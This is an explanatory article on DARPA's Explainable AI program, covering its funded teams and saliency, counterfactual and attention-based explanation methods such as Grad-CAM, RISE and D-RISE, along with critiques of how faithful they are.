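# What the DARPA Explainable AI Teams Built, and What Became of It

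## What did DARPA ask for, and whom did it fund?

The Explainable Artificial Intelligence program (XAI) ran from May 2017 to 2021 at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the United States Department of Defense. DARPA paid eleven teams from universities and companies to build AI systems that could explain their outputs to the people relying on them, and a twelfth team to study the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the program's evaluator. Researchers also use "explainable AI", in lower case, for a wider field that began decades before the program and has continued since it ended.

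*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) dates the plan to 2015. DARPA issued the call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, with David Gunning as program manager. In the call, DARPA attributed the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Early systems applied logic to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their reasoning steps. But they were too expensive to build and proved brittle outside the laboratory. Later systems learn from data and form their own internal representations, which work better but can't be read directly.

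The aim was that end users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. An end user is a person who depends on a system's output but did not build the system. DARPA's examples were an intelligence analyst whose software recommends some activity for investigation, and a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions. The word "appropriately" matters, because an explanation that raises a user's confidence in a wrong answer does harm. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe appropriate trust as knowing when to trust a system's recommendations and when not to. (David Aha led the evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory.)

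Gunning's slides for a bidders' briefing the day after the call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), listed what a user should be able to find out: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. DARPA expected the least on correcting errors. It acknowledged in the call that this was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time, and Gunning's slides listed it as extra credit.

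### Some terms

Most of the systems were neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function built from layers of simple parts called units, or artificial neurons. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂, … from the layer below and outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where f is a fixed function and the weights w₁, w₂, … and b are adjustable numbers. Many image networks use convolutional layers, in which the same small set of weights slides across the whole picture and produces a grid of outputs called a channel. Researchers usually count one channel as one unit.

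During training, a program feeds the network a great many examples, such as a photograph with the label "cat". For each one, it measures how far the output is from the label and adjusts every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. Nobody writes down the rule that results. Gunning's November 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gave the standard description of the network's layers, in which units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, those in later layers to more complex structures, and those near the top to abstract concepts. This description is a useful sketch, but it does not tell a user why the network assigns a 93% probability to "cat" for a particular photograph.

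Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward instead of by labelled example. An agent, such as a program that flies a simulated drone, takes actions, receives a score and increasingly favours the actions that led to higher scores. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

A post hoc explanation is computed for a finished model that was built without explanation in mind. It can sound right and still be wrong about the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what caused the model's output.

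Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Given a street scene with a red bus and the question "What colour is the bus?", the system should answer "red". Four of the eleven developer teams listed VQA among their first test problems.

### Three strategies

DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods tended to be the least explainable, so it wanted a range of techniques for future developers to choose from. It described three strategies in its call for proposals and told bidders they could follow any of them, combine them or propose something completely different.

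Deep explanation modifies a deep network (one with many layers), or adds to it, so that it produces explanations as well as answers. For example, one network might label a photograph of a bird a downy woodpecker, and a second network, trained to write text, might add that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. The first network can stay as accurate as it was, but the second may have learned what people say about woodpeckers rather than what the first network responded to. DARPA noted in the call that this method does not explicitly identify the meaningful features of the original network.

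An interpretable model is one that a person can read directly. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which earlier researchers had used to predict strokes. A rule list is a short series of if-then statements that a doctor reads from the top: if the patient has a certain condition, the risk is one figure; otherwise, if the patient is over a certain age, it is another. The list is the model itself, so the doctor can see exactly how it reaches a prediction. DARPA acknowledged that such models might perform less well.

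Model induction treats the finished model as a black box and experiments on it to infer a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. For example, if a filter has marked an email as spam, one can delete a few words at a time, record how the filter's score changes, and fit a short list of weighted words that reproduces its behaviour for similar emails. DARPA wanted this method because it works on almost any model, but the result is an approximation and may be a poor one.

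The categories overlapped in practice. In the 2017 update, Gunning listed Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts contractor, among the teams working on deep explanation but also labelled its approach model induction.

### Test areas and schedule

Gunning told TechTalks in *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) that DARPA likes to work on technologies that are good for both civilians and defence. The two test areas, though, came from military needs.

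In the first, data analytics, an analyst searches a mass of video, images and text. An algorithm recommends items, such as a clip it labels as showing two trucks loading, and the analyst decides which ones to report or pursue. These algorithms raise many false alarms, and they perform worse as conditions diverge from their training data. A good explanation should help the analyst notice both problems. The machine learning problem is classification, or sorting inputs into categories.

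In the second area, autonomy, an operator sends autonomous vehicles on missions. The system learns a policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator, flies its missions there, and explains its behaviour in an after-action review. The operator then decides which future tasks to delegate to it. DARPA wanted the explanations to cover high-level decisions that would matter to the operator, not low-level motor control.

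The teams often worked on problems somewhat removed from either setting. Gunning and Aha list the strategy game StarCraft II, Atari games, pedestrian detection, cooking videos and questions about films among the first test problems. These were convenient because public data sets and simulators already existed, but success on them is only indirect evidence of success with analysts and drone operators.

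Phase 1 was to last 18 months from May 2017, and each team would demonstrate its system on problems of its own choosing. Phase 2 was to last 30 months, with all teams in an area working on common problems set by the evaluator. The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018, and two more followed in Phase 2. The program dropped the common problems because, according to Gunning and colleagues, it soon seemed more valuable to try many approaches across many domains. As a result, each team's numbers come from its own task and can't be used to rank one team's method against another's.

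The Naval Research Laboratory provided a shared template for the Phase 1 experiments. People would do a task under four conditions: with the XAI system but no explanations, with full explanations, with partial explanations, and with a conventional state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the XAI system with the conventional one shows whether building for explainability reduced performance. Teams were to measure how satisfied users were, how well they understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system at the right times.

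Each developer team had to deliver software to DARPA at the end of the program. On the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised a toolkit library of machine learning and interface modules that others could refine for defence or commercial use. Its call for proposals strongly encouraged open-source terms.

### The teams

In the 2016 briefing, Gunning told bidders to expect eight to twelve developer teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those planned rates, eleven teams would cost between about $35 million and $88 million over four years, but actual spending may have differed. Each team needed one group for machine learning and another for human-computer interaction, because DARPA thought breakthroughs would come from combining the two.

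The table follows the team descriptions in Gunning and Aha, with Stanford added from Gunning's 2017 update.

| Lead | Partners | Approach | Test area |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Extra networks that explain a trained one; networks made of readable modules | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | University of Massachusetts, Brown University | Experiments on a trained model to build a causal model of it | Both |
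| UCLA | Oregon State, Michigan State | Graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts and causes | Both |
| Oregon State | None listed | Explanations of game-playing agents, for people testing them | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Carnegie Mellon, University of Michigan, University of Edinburgh, Army Cyber Institute | Cognitive model that puts a simulated drone's learned behaviour into human terms | Autonomy |
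| Carnegie Mellon | Stanford | Reinforcement learning with explainable policies | Autonomy |
| SRI International | University of Toronto, University of Guelph, UC San Diego | Attention-based networks that show evidence for their answers | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Georgia Tech, MIT, UT Austin | Concept labels for units, heat maps and text for VQA | Data analytics |
| UT Dallas | UCLA, Texas A&M, IIT Delhi | Readable models that combine logic and probability | Data analytics |
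| Texas A&M | Washington State | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones | Data analytics |
| Rutgers | None listed | Training examples selected to teach users what a model has learned | Data analytics |
| Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) | MacroCognition, Michigan Tech | Psychology of explanation and how to measure it | None (advised the others) |

DARPA asked the psychology team for a summary of existing theories of explanation, and then for a computational model that could predict how well a given explanation would work. The team also helped the Naval Research Laboratory decide what to measure.

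UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon and Texas A&M each led one team and supplied researchers to another, so a university's name on a paper is not enough to identify the team that produced it.

### What counts as the program's influence

The program largely paid people to continue what they were already doing, so it is easy to give it too much credit. Several researchers whose work DARPA cited as promising in its call later joined funded teams. Trevor Darrell and Zeynep Akata, who co-wrote the paper cited for a second network that writes explanations, joined Berkeley's team. David Jensen, cited for learning causal models, joined the team led by Charles River Analytics. Song-Chun Zhu and Sinisa Todorovic, cited for interpretable grammars, joined UCLA's, and Margaret Burnett and Weng-Keen Wong, cited for an early explanation interface, joined Oregon State's.

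Two of the best-known methods associated with the program were published before its work began in May 2017, so they could not have come out of it. *Grad-CAM*, which marks the regions of an image that most affect a network's output, appeared in October 2016. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which matches individual units to concepts such as objects, textures and colours, appeared in April 2017. Both are easy to mistake for products of the program because they had links to it. The Raytheon BBN team listed Grad-CAM as a component of its system and had Antonio Torralba, a co-author of *Network Dissection*, as its MIT investigator. Gunning also gave *Network Dissection* a slide of its own in his 2017 program update.

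A claim that later work descends from the program needs one of three kinds of documentary evidence, the first of which is a funding acknowledgement. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (November 2017), the MIT group's follow-up paper, acknowledges funding from an XAI contract, along with National Science Foundation grants, a fellowship funded by the Office of Naval Research, and support from Toyota, Google and Amazon. The program therefore helped pay to extend a method that it had not paid to invent. The acknowledgement does not show how large DARPA's share was, or whether the work would have gone ahead without it.

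Reuse also counts if a later tool runs a team's software or applies its published procedure and cites it. If the procedure predates May 2017, the researchers get the credit for it, and the program gets credit only for the additions it funded.

The last kind of evidence is a team member continuing the same line of work after the contract ends. This is weaker than the other two kinds because researchers have many projects and sponsors. A former team member's new work on a different subject is not evidence, and neither is resemblance, since two groups can arrive at heat maps or names for neurons independently.

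## How did the teams show which parts of an image mattered?

Several teams explained image classifiers with saliency maps, which are heat maps over a picture that mark the parts that most affected the model's output. For example, if a network labels a photograph of sheep "cow", the map might show that the label came from the one black sheep in the flock. Gunning and Aha report that Oregon State also looked into saliency for game-playing agents.

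Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive a network's output is to each part of an image, which requires access to the network's internals. Its senior authors, Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, became the Georgia Tech members of the Raytheon BBN team. RISE, which Boston University researchers developed on the Berkeley team, works without that access by hiding parts of the image and measuring how the output changes.

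### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) uses information from a network's last convolutional layer. Units there respond to fairly complex features, such as parts of objects, and each channel is still a grid that keeps the image's layout. In VGG-16, a standard image network of the time, the grid has 14 × 14 positions.

Call the grid for channel k Aᵏ, and its value at row i and column j Aᵏᵢⱼ. To explain the class "cat", one runs the image through the network, records all the grids and takes the network's raw score y for "cat". One then computes the gradient ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, which is how fast the score would rise if that one value increased slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions in the grid gives a single weight for the channel:

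αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero (an operation called ReLU):

Lᵢⱼ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Suppose there are only two channels. One responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat", and the other responds to water and has a weight of −0.3. At a position where the ear channel has the value 4 and the water channel has the value 1, the map's value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Where the values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9, which the method replaces with 0. Negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture, and keeping them makes the method worse at locating objects. Finally, a program stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

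Grad-CAM takes one run of the network forwards and part of a run backwards, so it needs much less computation than hiding one patch after another. It also needs no retraining. An earlier method called CAM worked only on networks with a particular arrangement of final layers, and for those networks Grad-CAM gives the same map.

The method also works for visual question answering, where each possible answer has a score and so can have its own map. In one example from *Grad-CAM*, the model was asked the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

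The maps are coarse, though. A blob over a cat shows where the evidence for "tiger cat" is, but not whether the network used the stripes, the ears or something else. To get finer detail, the inventors multiplied their map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that traces gradients back to individual pixels. The combined version, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the stripes. The inventors showed pictures from both methods to 43 crowd workers and asked which of two objects each picture was explaining. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation alone.

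The inventors also checked whether the maps were faithful by comparing them with maps made by hiding patches of the image and measuring how much the score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would mean that both maps ranked all the regions in the same order. Grad-CAM was the more faithful of the two by this measure, but it only weakly matched the effect of hiding patches.

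Its most persuasive use was finding bias in a data set. The inventors trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but got only 82% right on a more balanced test. The maps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the inventors added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the same number of pictures per class, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps did what DARPA wanted explanations to do, exposing a fault that ordinary testing had missed and suggesting how to fix it.

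All of this predates the program. Batra and Parikh later received an XAI grant, which they acknowledged among many other sources of funding when they extended the method.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, acknowledged partial support from the XAI program, and this method does date from the program's lifetime. The name stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. One hides random parts of an image thousands of times, records the model's score each time, and gives each pixel roughly the average score over the versions in which it was visible:

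S(λ) ≈ [1 / (E[M] · N)] Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here λ is a pixel, I is the image and N is the number of masks. Each mask Mᵢ has a 1 where the image stays visible and a 0 where it goes black, and ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel. The model's score for the masked image is f(I ⊙ Mᵢ), and E[M] is the chance that a mask leaves a given pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that the result is exactly the model's mean score when the pixel is visible, if one ignores some smoothing of the masks.

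The arithmetic is easy to follow on an image with four cells. Say a dog's head is in cell A, its body is in B, and C and D contain only grass. The model gives a blank picture a "dog" score of 0.1, adds 0.6 if it can see the head and adds 0.2 if it can see the body. The person running RISE doesn't know this and sees only the scores:

| Mask | Visible cells | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.9 |
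| 2 | A, C | 0.7 |
| 3 | B, D | 0.3 |
| 4 | C, D | 0.1 |

Each cell is visible in half the masks, so E[M] is 0.5 and the divisor is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Cell A gets (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, B gets (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, C gets (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = 0.4, and D gets (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2.

The head gets the highest value, as it should. But C gets twice as much as D, even though the grass has no effect in either cell, because C shared a mask with the head and D did not. Adding the two missing pairs, A with D (score 0.7) and B with C (score 0.3), changes the values to about 0.77 for A, 0.50 for B, and 0.37 for both C and D. RISE needs so many masks to even out these chance pairings. A pixel with no effect still does not get a value of zero, so only the differences between pixels are meaningful.

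Petsiuk and colleagues hid regions of a photograph rather than single pixels, because hiding pixels one by one would create an enormous number of possible masks, and scattered black dots can change a classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. To make each mask, they kept or hid each cell of a 7 × 7 grid with equal probability, enlarged the grid so that the cells had soft edges, shifted it randomly, and cropped it to the image's 224 × 224 pixels. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper network. Even with that many masks, some maps were noisy, especially for pictures with objects of varying sizes.

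In one of their examples, ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep. They also applied the method to a captioning program, using the probability of the next word as the score. In a street scene, this gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

### From labels to detected objects

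RISE needs a single number to average, but an object detector produces many boxes, each with a position and a list of class probabilities. The boxes can also shift or vanish when part of the image is blacked out. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which solves this by measuring how well the detector still finds the target object.

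For every masked image, they compare the target box t with each box j that the detector proposes:

s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The cosine term measures how similar their class probabilities are, and Oⱼ is the detector's estimate of the probability that box j contains any object. Some detectors do not give this estimate, in which case the term drops out. If the three terms are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.36. Because the terms are multiplied, a box scores low if either its position or its label is wrong. The highest similarity among the proposals becomes the mask's weight, and the map is the weighted sum of all the masks.

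The maps often extended beyond the box that the detector had drawn, or covered only part of it, so they showed information that the box did not. One detector relied on ski poles to find skis and on the tap to find a sink, and the map for a laptop centred on the Apple logo. A developer can also draw a box around an object that the detector missed and see what counted for or against finding it, because the target box need not come from the detector.

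With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics processor. That is fast enough for investigating a failure but too slow for a live video feed.

The link between D-RISE and the program is well documented. D-RISE reuses the masks from RISE, shares two authors with it, and acknowledges XAI funding. Petsiuk did the work as an intern at Adobe Research, and four of his six co-authors worked for Adobe, so Adobe was building on RISE before the program ended.

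### Checking the maps

A common way to score a saliency map is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the map's highest point falls inside the box a person drew around the object. With VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs, RISE scored 87.3% and the best competitor 80.0%. With ResNet50, CAM scored higher than RISE, 90.6% to 88.9%.

However, the pointing game scores a map by whether it matches human annotations. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map will mark the road, which counts as a miss. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that need no human annotation.

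To compute the deletion score, a program blacks out pixels from most to least important according to the map, re-runs the model after each step, and measures the area under the curve of the model's score. A good map ranks the important pixels first, so the model's score drops fast and the area is small. In the four-cell example, deleting A, B, C and D in that order takes the model's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, where it stays. The area is 0.25. Deleting the grass first and the head last gives an area of 0.75.

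The insertion score runs the other way. The program starts with a blurred image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a large area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, with a method that slides a grey square over the image, and with LIME, an earlier black-box method that hides patches and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. They used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection:

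| Method | ResNet50 deletion (lower is better) | ResNet50 insertion (higher is better) | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best score in every column, but the comparison somewhat favored it. LIME had 1,000 samples per image, while RISE had 4,000 or 8,000. The deletion test also closely resembles how RISE makes its maps, since both turn pixels black and record the score. Another problem is that a half-black photograph is unlike anything the model saw in training. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that restoring an oval patch to a plain canvas might make a classifier report a balloon. They started the insertion test from a blurred image to reduce this problem, but kept plain black for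 deletion because classifiers inferred the contents of small blurred regions too easily.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check in 2018. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes can't be showing what the trained network learned. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, the maps from some widely accepted methods did not change significantly. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. They had looked convincing because a viewer who sees the outline of a dog assumes that the network used the dog.

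The Grad-CAM paper had reported a related weakness in Guided Backpropagation. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, its map for "cat" was almost identical to its map for "dog". This weakness also casts some doubt on Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation and only its coarse location from Grad-CAM.

D-RISE passed the randomisation test because its maps became unintelligible when its inventors randomised the detector's weights. One would expect this of a method that uses only the model's outputs. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, but the map could still distort this and mark the wrong region. The test also can't show whether people will draw the right conclusion from the map.

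### Swapping parts of two photographs

A heat map can highlight a bird's head without showing a novice what is special about it. The BBN team wanted a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output. *Grad-CAM* already included what it called a counterfactual. It reversed the sign of the gradients to mark the regions that counted against a class, such as the dog in a picture that the network should label "cat". This shows what to remove from the image, but not what would have to be there instead.

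In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Yash Goyal, at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues showed which parts of an image mattered by comparing it with a second image. Suppose a network labels a picture "eared grebe" and the user asks why it isn't a horned grebe. The method takes another picture, which the network does label "horned grebe", and searches for a region in each picture so that pasting the second bird's region over the first's pushes the network towards "horned grebe". The user sees both regions outlined and can compare them. The BBN team's retrospective, *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), shows the same procedure turning a handwritten 1 into a 4. The team also used the bird pairs to teach people to identify species.

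This search doesn't require the two regions to correspond, so it could replace a wing with a beak if that moved the score most. *SCOUT* (2020), a competing method, found that the earlier one sometimes picked out irrelevant features such as the background. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) kept the swapping but required both regions to contain the same part of the bird. It also drew on several comparison photographs instead of one. It reports that its swaps were 27% more semantically consistent than a competing method's and that its search ran about ten times faster.

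But consistency may make an explanation less faithful to the network. If a network tells two species apart by the water behind them, a method that only swaps heads for heads and wings for wings will hide that. A student learning about birds would still prefer to see matching parts swapped, but an engineer checking the classifier would need to know that it relies on the water.

### Using the maps to improve a model

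Two groups used saliency to make a model more accurate rather than to show users which parts of an image mattered. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observation that the correct answer is often among a classifier's top few guesses. On a set of 120 dog breeds, the first guess was right 86.9% of the time, but the top five guesses included the right breed 98.9% of the time.

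Guided Zoom chooses among the classifier's guesses by checking whether the evidence for each one looks like the evidence for the same class in training. It maps the evidence in an image with contrastive Excitation Backprop, which passes a signal back through the network and removes evidence shared with other classes. For each training photograph that the classifier got right, the researchers cut out a square around the map's highest point. They blacked out that spot, recomputed the map and cut out a second patch, then repeated the process for a third. For a bird, the three patches might be the head, the tail and a wing. The researchers then trained a second network to name the species from these patches alone.

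For a new photograph, the program cuts out three patches for each of the top guesses and adds up the scores, weighting the original classifier's score by 0.4 and the patch scores by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the classifier gives a yellow-throated vireo 0.5 and a yellow-breasted chat 0.4. If the second network gives the vireo 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 on its patches, the vireo's total is 0.31. If the chat gets 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on its patches, its total is 0.57, and the program changes its answer to the chat.

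With ResNet-101 as the classifier and its top three guesses as candidates, accuracy on 200 bird species rose from 82.3% to 85.0%. Using the top five raised it to 85.4%. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's Matt Turek credits the technique to the Berkeley team and reports increases from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gain was smaller when the original classifier was better. On birds, the accuracy of MA-CNN, a network designed for fine distinctions, rose from 86.5% to 87.7%.

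Some of these gains may not come from checking the evidence. Guided Zoom also adds a second network and gives it a closer view of the bird, and either might help by itself. To separate the effects, one would have to give the second network patches from random places and measure how much of the improvement remained.

The BBN team's method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), changes how the model is trained. VQA models often learn to answer from the question alone. If nearly every banana in the training data is yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the picture. The team collected maps of the regions that people considered important for answering a question, then trained the network to bring its own gradient-based importance scores, calculated much as in Grad-CAM, closer to these maps. This was meant to make the network rely on the marked regions, which is a stronger requirement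 than giving them high attention weights.

They tested it on VQA-CP, a version of a standard VQA data set whose test answers have a very different distribution from its training answers, so habits like assuming bananas are yellow stop working. Ferguson and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.73%, against 41.17% for earlier methods that used the same base network. They needed human maps for only 6% of the training images, though they acknowledge that this was extra supervision. The result shows that the model relied less on habit, but accuracy alone can't show that using the right regions was the reason. Training on almost any additional target can make a model rely less on habit, and ruling this out would require a comparison with deliberately wrong maps.

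### Later uses

Researchers with no evident connection to the program later used its black-box methods. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) applied D-RISE to a nodule detector for medical images. In one case, the detector drew two boxes, but only the left one contained a nodule. D-RISE produced a separate map for each box, so a doctor could examine the false alarm by itself. The other methods in the comparison produced maps that mixed the two.

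In industry, *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) compared LIME, RISE, D-RISE and a new method called D-MFPP. It found that LIME and RISE could be adapted to detectors but explained only a box's label, not its position. D-MFPP extends another classifier method to detectors, as D-RISE extended RISE. *Explaining What Machines See*, a September 2025 survey of explanation methods for object detectors, still included RISE and repeated the reason its inventors gave for its appeal, that it needs no access to the model's internals. These papers show that researchers kept using the methods, but not that hospitals or factories rely on them.

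Access to internals matters more now that many image systems are transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to the next step. Grad-CAM was designed around convolutional channels and needs adapting for transformers, while RISE can run on them unchanged. RISE should also work on vision-language models, which take images and text and write an answer, because they assign a probability to each possible next word, as the captioning model in the 2018 experiment did. But a commercial service that returns only finished text doesn't supply those probabilities, and running a large model several thousand times to explain one word would be expensive.

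## Could a system justify its answer in words?

With a heat map, the user has to work out how the marked region relates to the answer. If the question is "Is it cloudy?", a map that marks the sky is little help, because the sky is relevant whether it is cloudy or not. Several XAI teams therefore had their systems write a sentence as well. Gunning and Aha describe SRI International's version as "show-and-tell explanations", in which a written justification appears beside the visual evidence. Berkeley's team did much the same for visual question answering and for driving. Both teams used attention weights for the visual part.

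### Attention weights

Attention weights set how much each part of an input contributes to a network's next step. A typical VQA network of the time divided the image into a grid and described each cell i with a list of numbers hᵢ. From that list and the question, it computed a score sᵢ for the cell. It then turned the scores into weights that add up to 1 and used them to take a weighted sum:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

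c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

With three cells that score 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Later layers compute the answer from c, so the first cell contributes the most. *Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, 2020) describes a system of this kind from SRI's team. When asked what animal is in a picture, the system answers "zebra" and explains its answer in several formats. The team produced these explanations from the attention features and people's annotations of the images.

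Using the weights as an explanation is appealing because the network has to compute them anyway, and a cell with a weight of zero adds nothing to c. But a high weight doesn't prove that the cell determined the answer. The layers before the weighted sum may also have mixed information from other parts of the image into hᵢ, so the weight on a cell may apply to more than what a person sees there.

### The dispute over attention

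Jain and Wallace tested the assumption on text-processing networks in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). Most of their results concern recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from one word to the next, so the numbers for each word also reflect the words around it.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient for each word and the change in the output when the word was deleted. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients was 0.37, compared with about 0.65 for a simpler network that encodes each word separately. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words often barely changed the output.

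In their best-known experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the output almost the same. In one negative review, the network originally put a high weight on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the network still gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative.

For example, suppose the encoder has spread the negative sentiment across the sentence, so that "waste", "was" and "movie" have the values −4, −4 and −1. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of −3.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, but the two heat maps are very different.

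One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words were decisive in the positive cases and changing the weights changed the network's output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had treated the attention weights as independent of the rest of the network. In a real network, the component that computes the weights is trained together with the layers that use them. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights one text at a time, without showing that any single trained network would produce all the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

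Wiegreffe and Pinter first gave every word the same weight. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needed attention for that task, so shuffling the weights there proves little. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights varied between runs. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a great deal, which makes the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less surprising in those cases.

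Next they trained a second network to copy the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights didn't move as far as Jain and Wallace's had. To check whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they imposed each set on a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDb, the simple network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original weights therefore held information about which words are useful.

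The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing and confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks. They think whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Their evidence supports using attention as a rough guide to useful words, but not telling a user that the network gave its answer because of the highlighted word. Neither paper tested VQA, but image networks also mix information between neighbouring positions, so the same caution probably applies to SRI's and Berkeley's maps.

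*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants a faithful measure of importance would choose attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose, and recommended that researchers switch to saliency methods. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, judged that the debate was "unlikely to be resolved soon".

Members of the XAI teams also grew more doubtful. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA* (2021), written for SRI, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues reported that attention maps often misled users by marking the right region when the answer was wrong. For example, a network can attend only to a group of giraffes and still miscount them. The researchers added error maps, which mark the regions likely to cause a mistake. *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*,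 an entry in the program's software toolkit, XAITK, reports that the two maps together helped users predict whether the model was correct.

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022), co-written by Song-Chun Zhu of UCLA's team, was more critical. Akula and Zhu considered only tasks where attention correlated well with other measures of importance, which removes Jain and Wallace's main complaint. They tested whether attention maps increased people's trust and reliance, and concluded that attention still could not serve as an explanation. Failing to increase trust is different from being unfaithful to the model, and a map that did increase trust would not necessarily be a good one, since DARPA wanted users to distrust wrong answers.

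### Pointing and justifying

Park, Hendricks and colleagues described Berkeley's main system for explaining VQA answers in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018). A first version, *Attentive Explanations*, appeared in December 2016, five months before the program's work began, and already reported results on both of the data sets described below. The February 2018 text lists no funders, but Gunning and Aha cite it as part of the Berkeley team's work. The program can therefore be credited with some connection to the later version, but not with the original idea.

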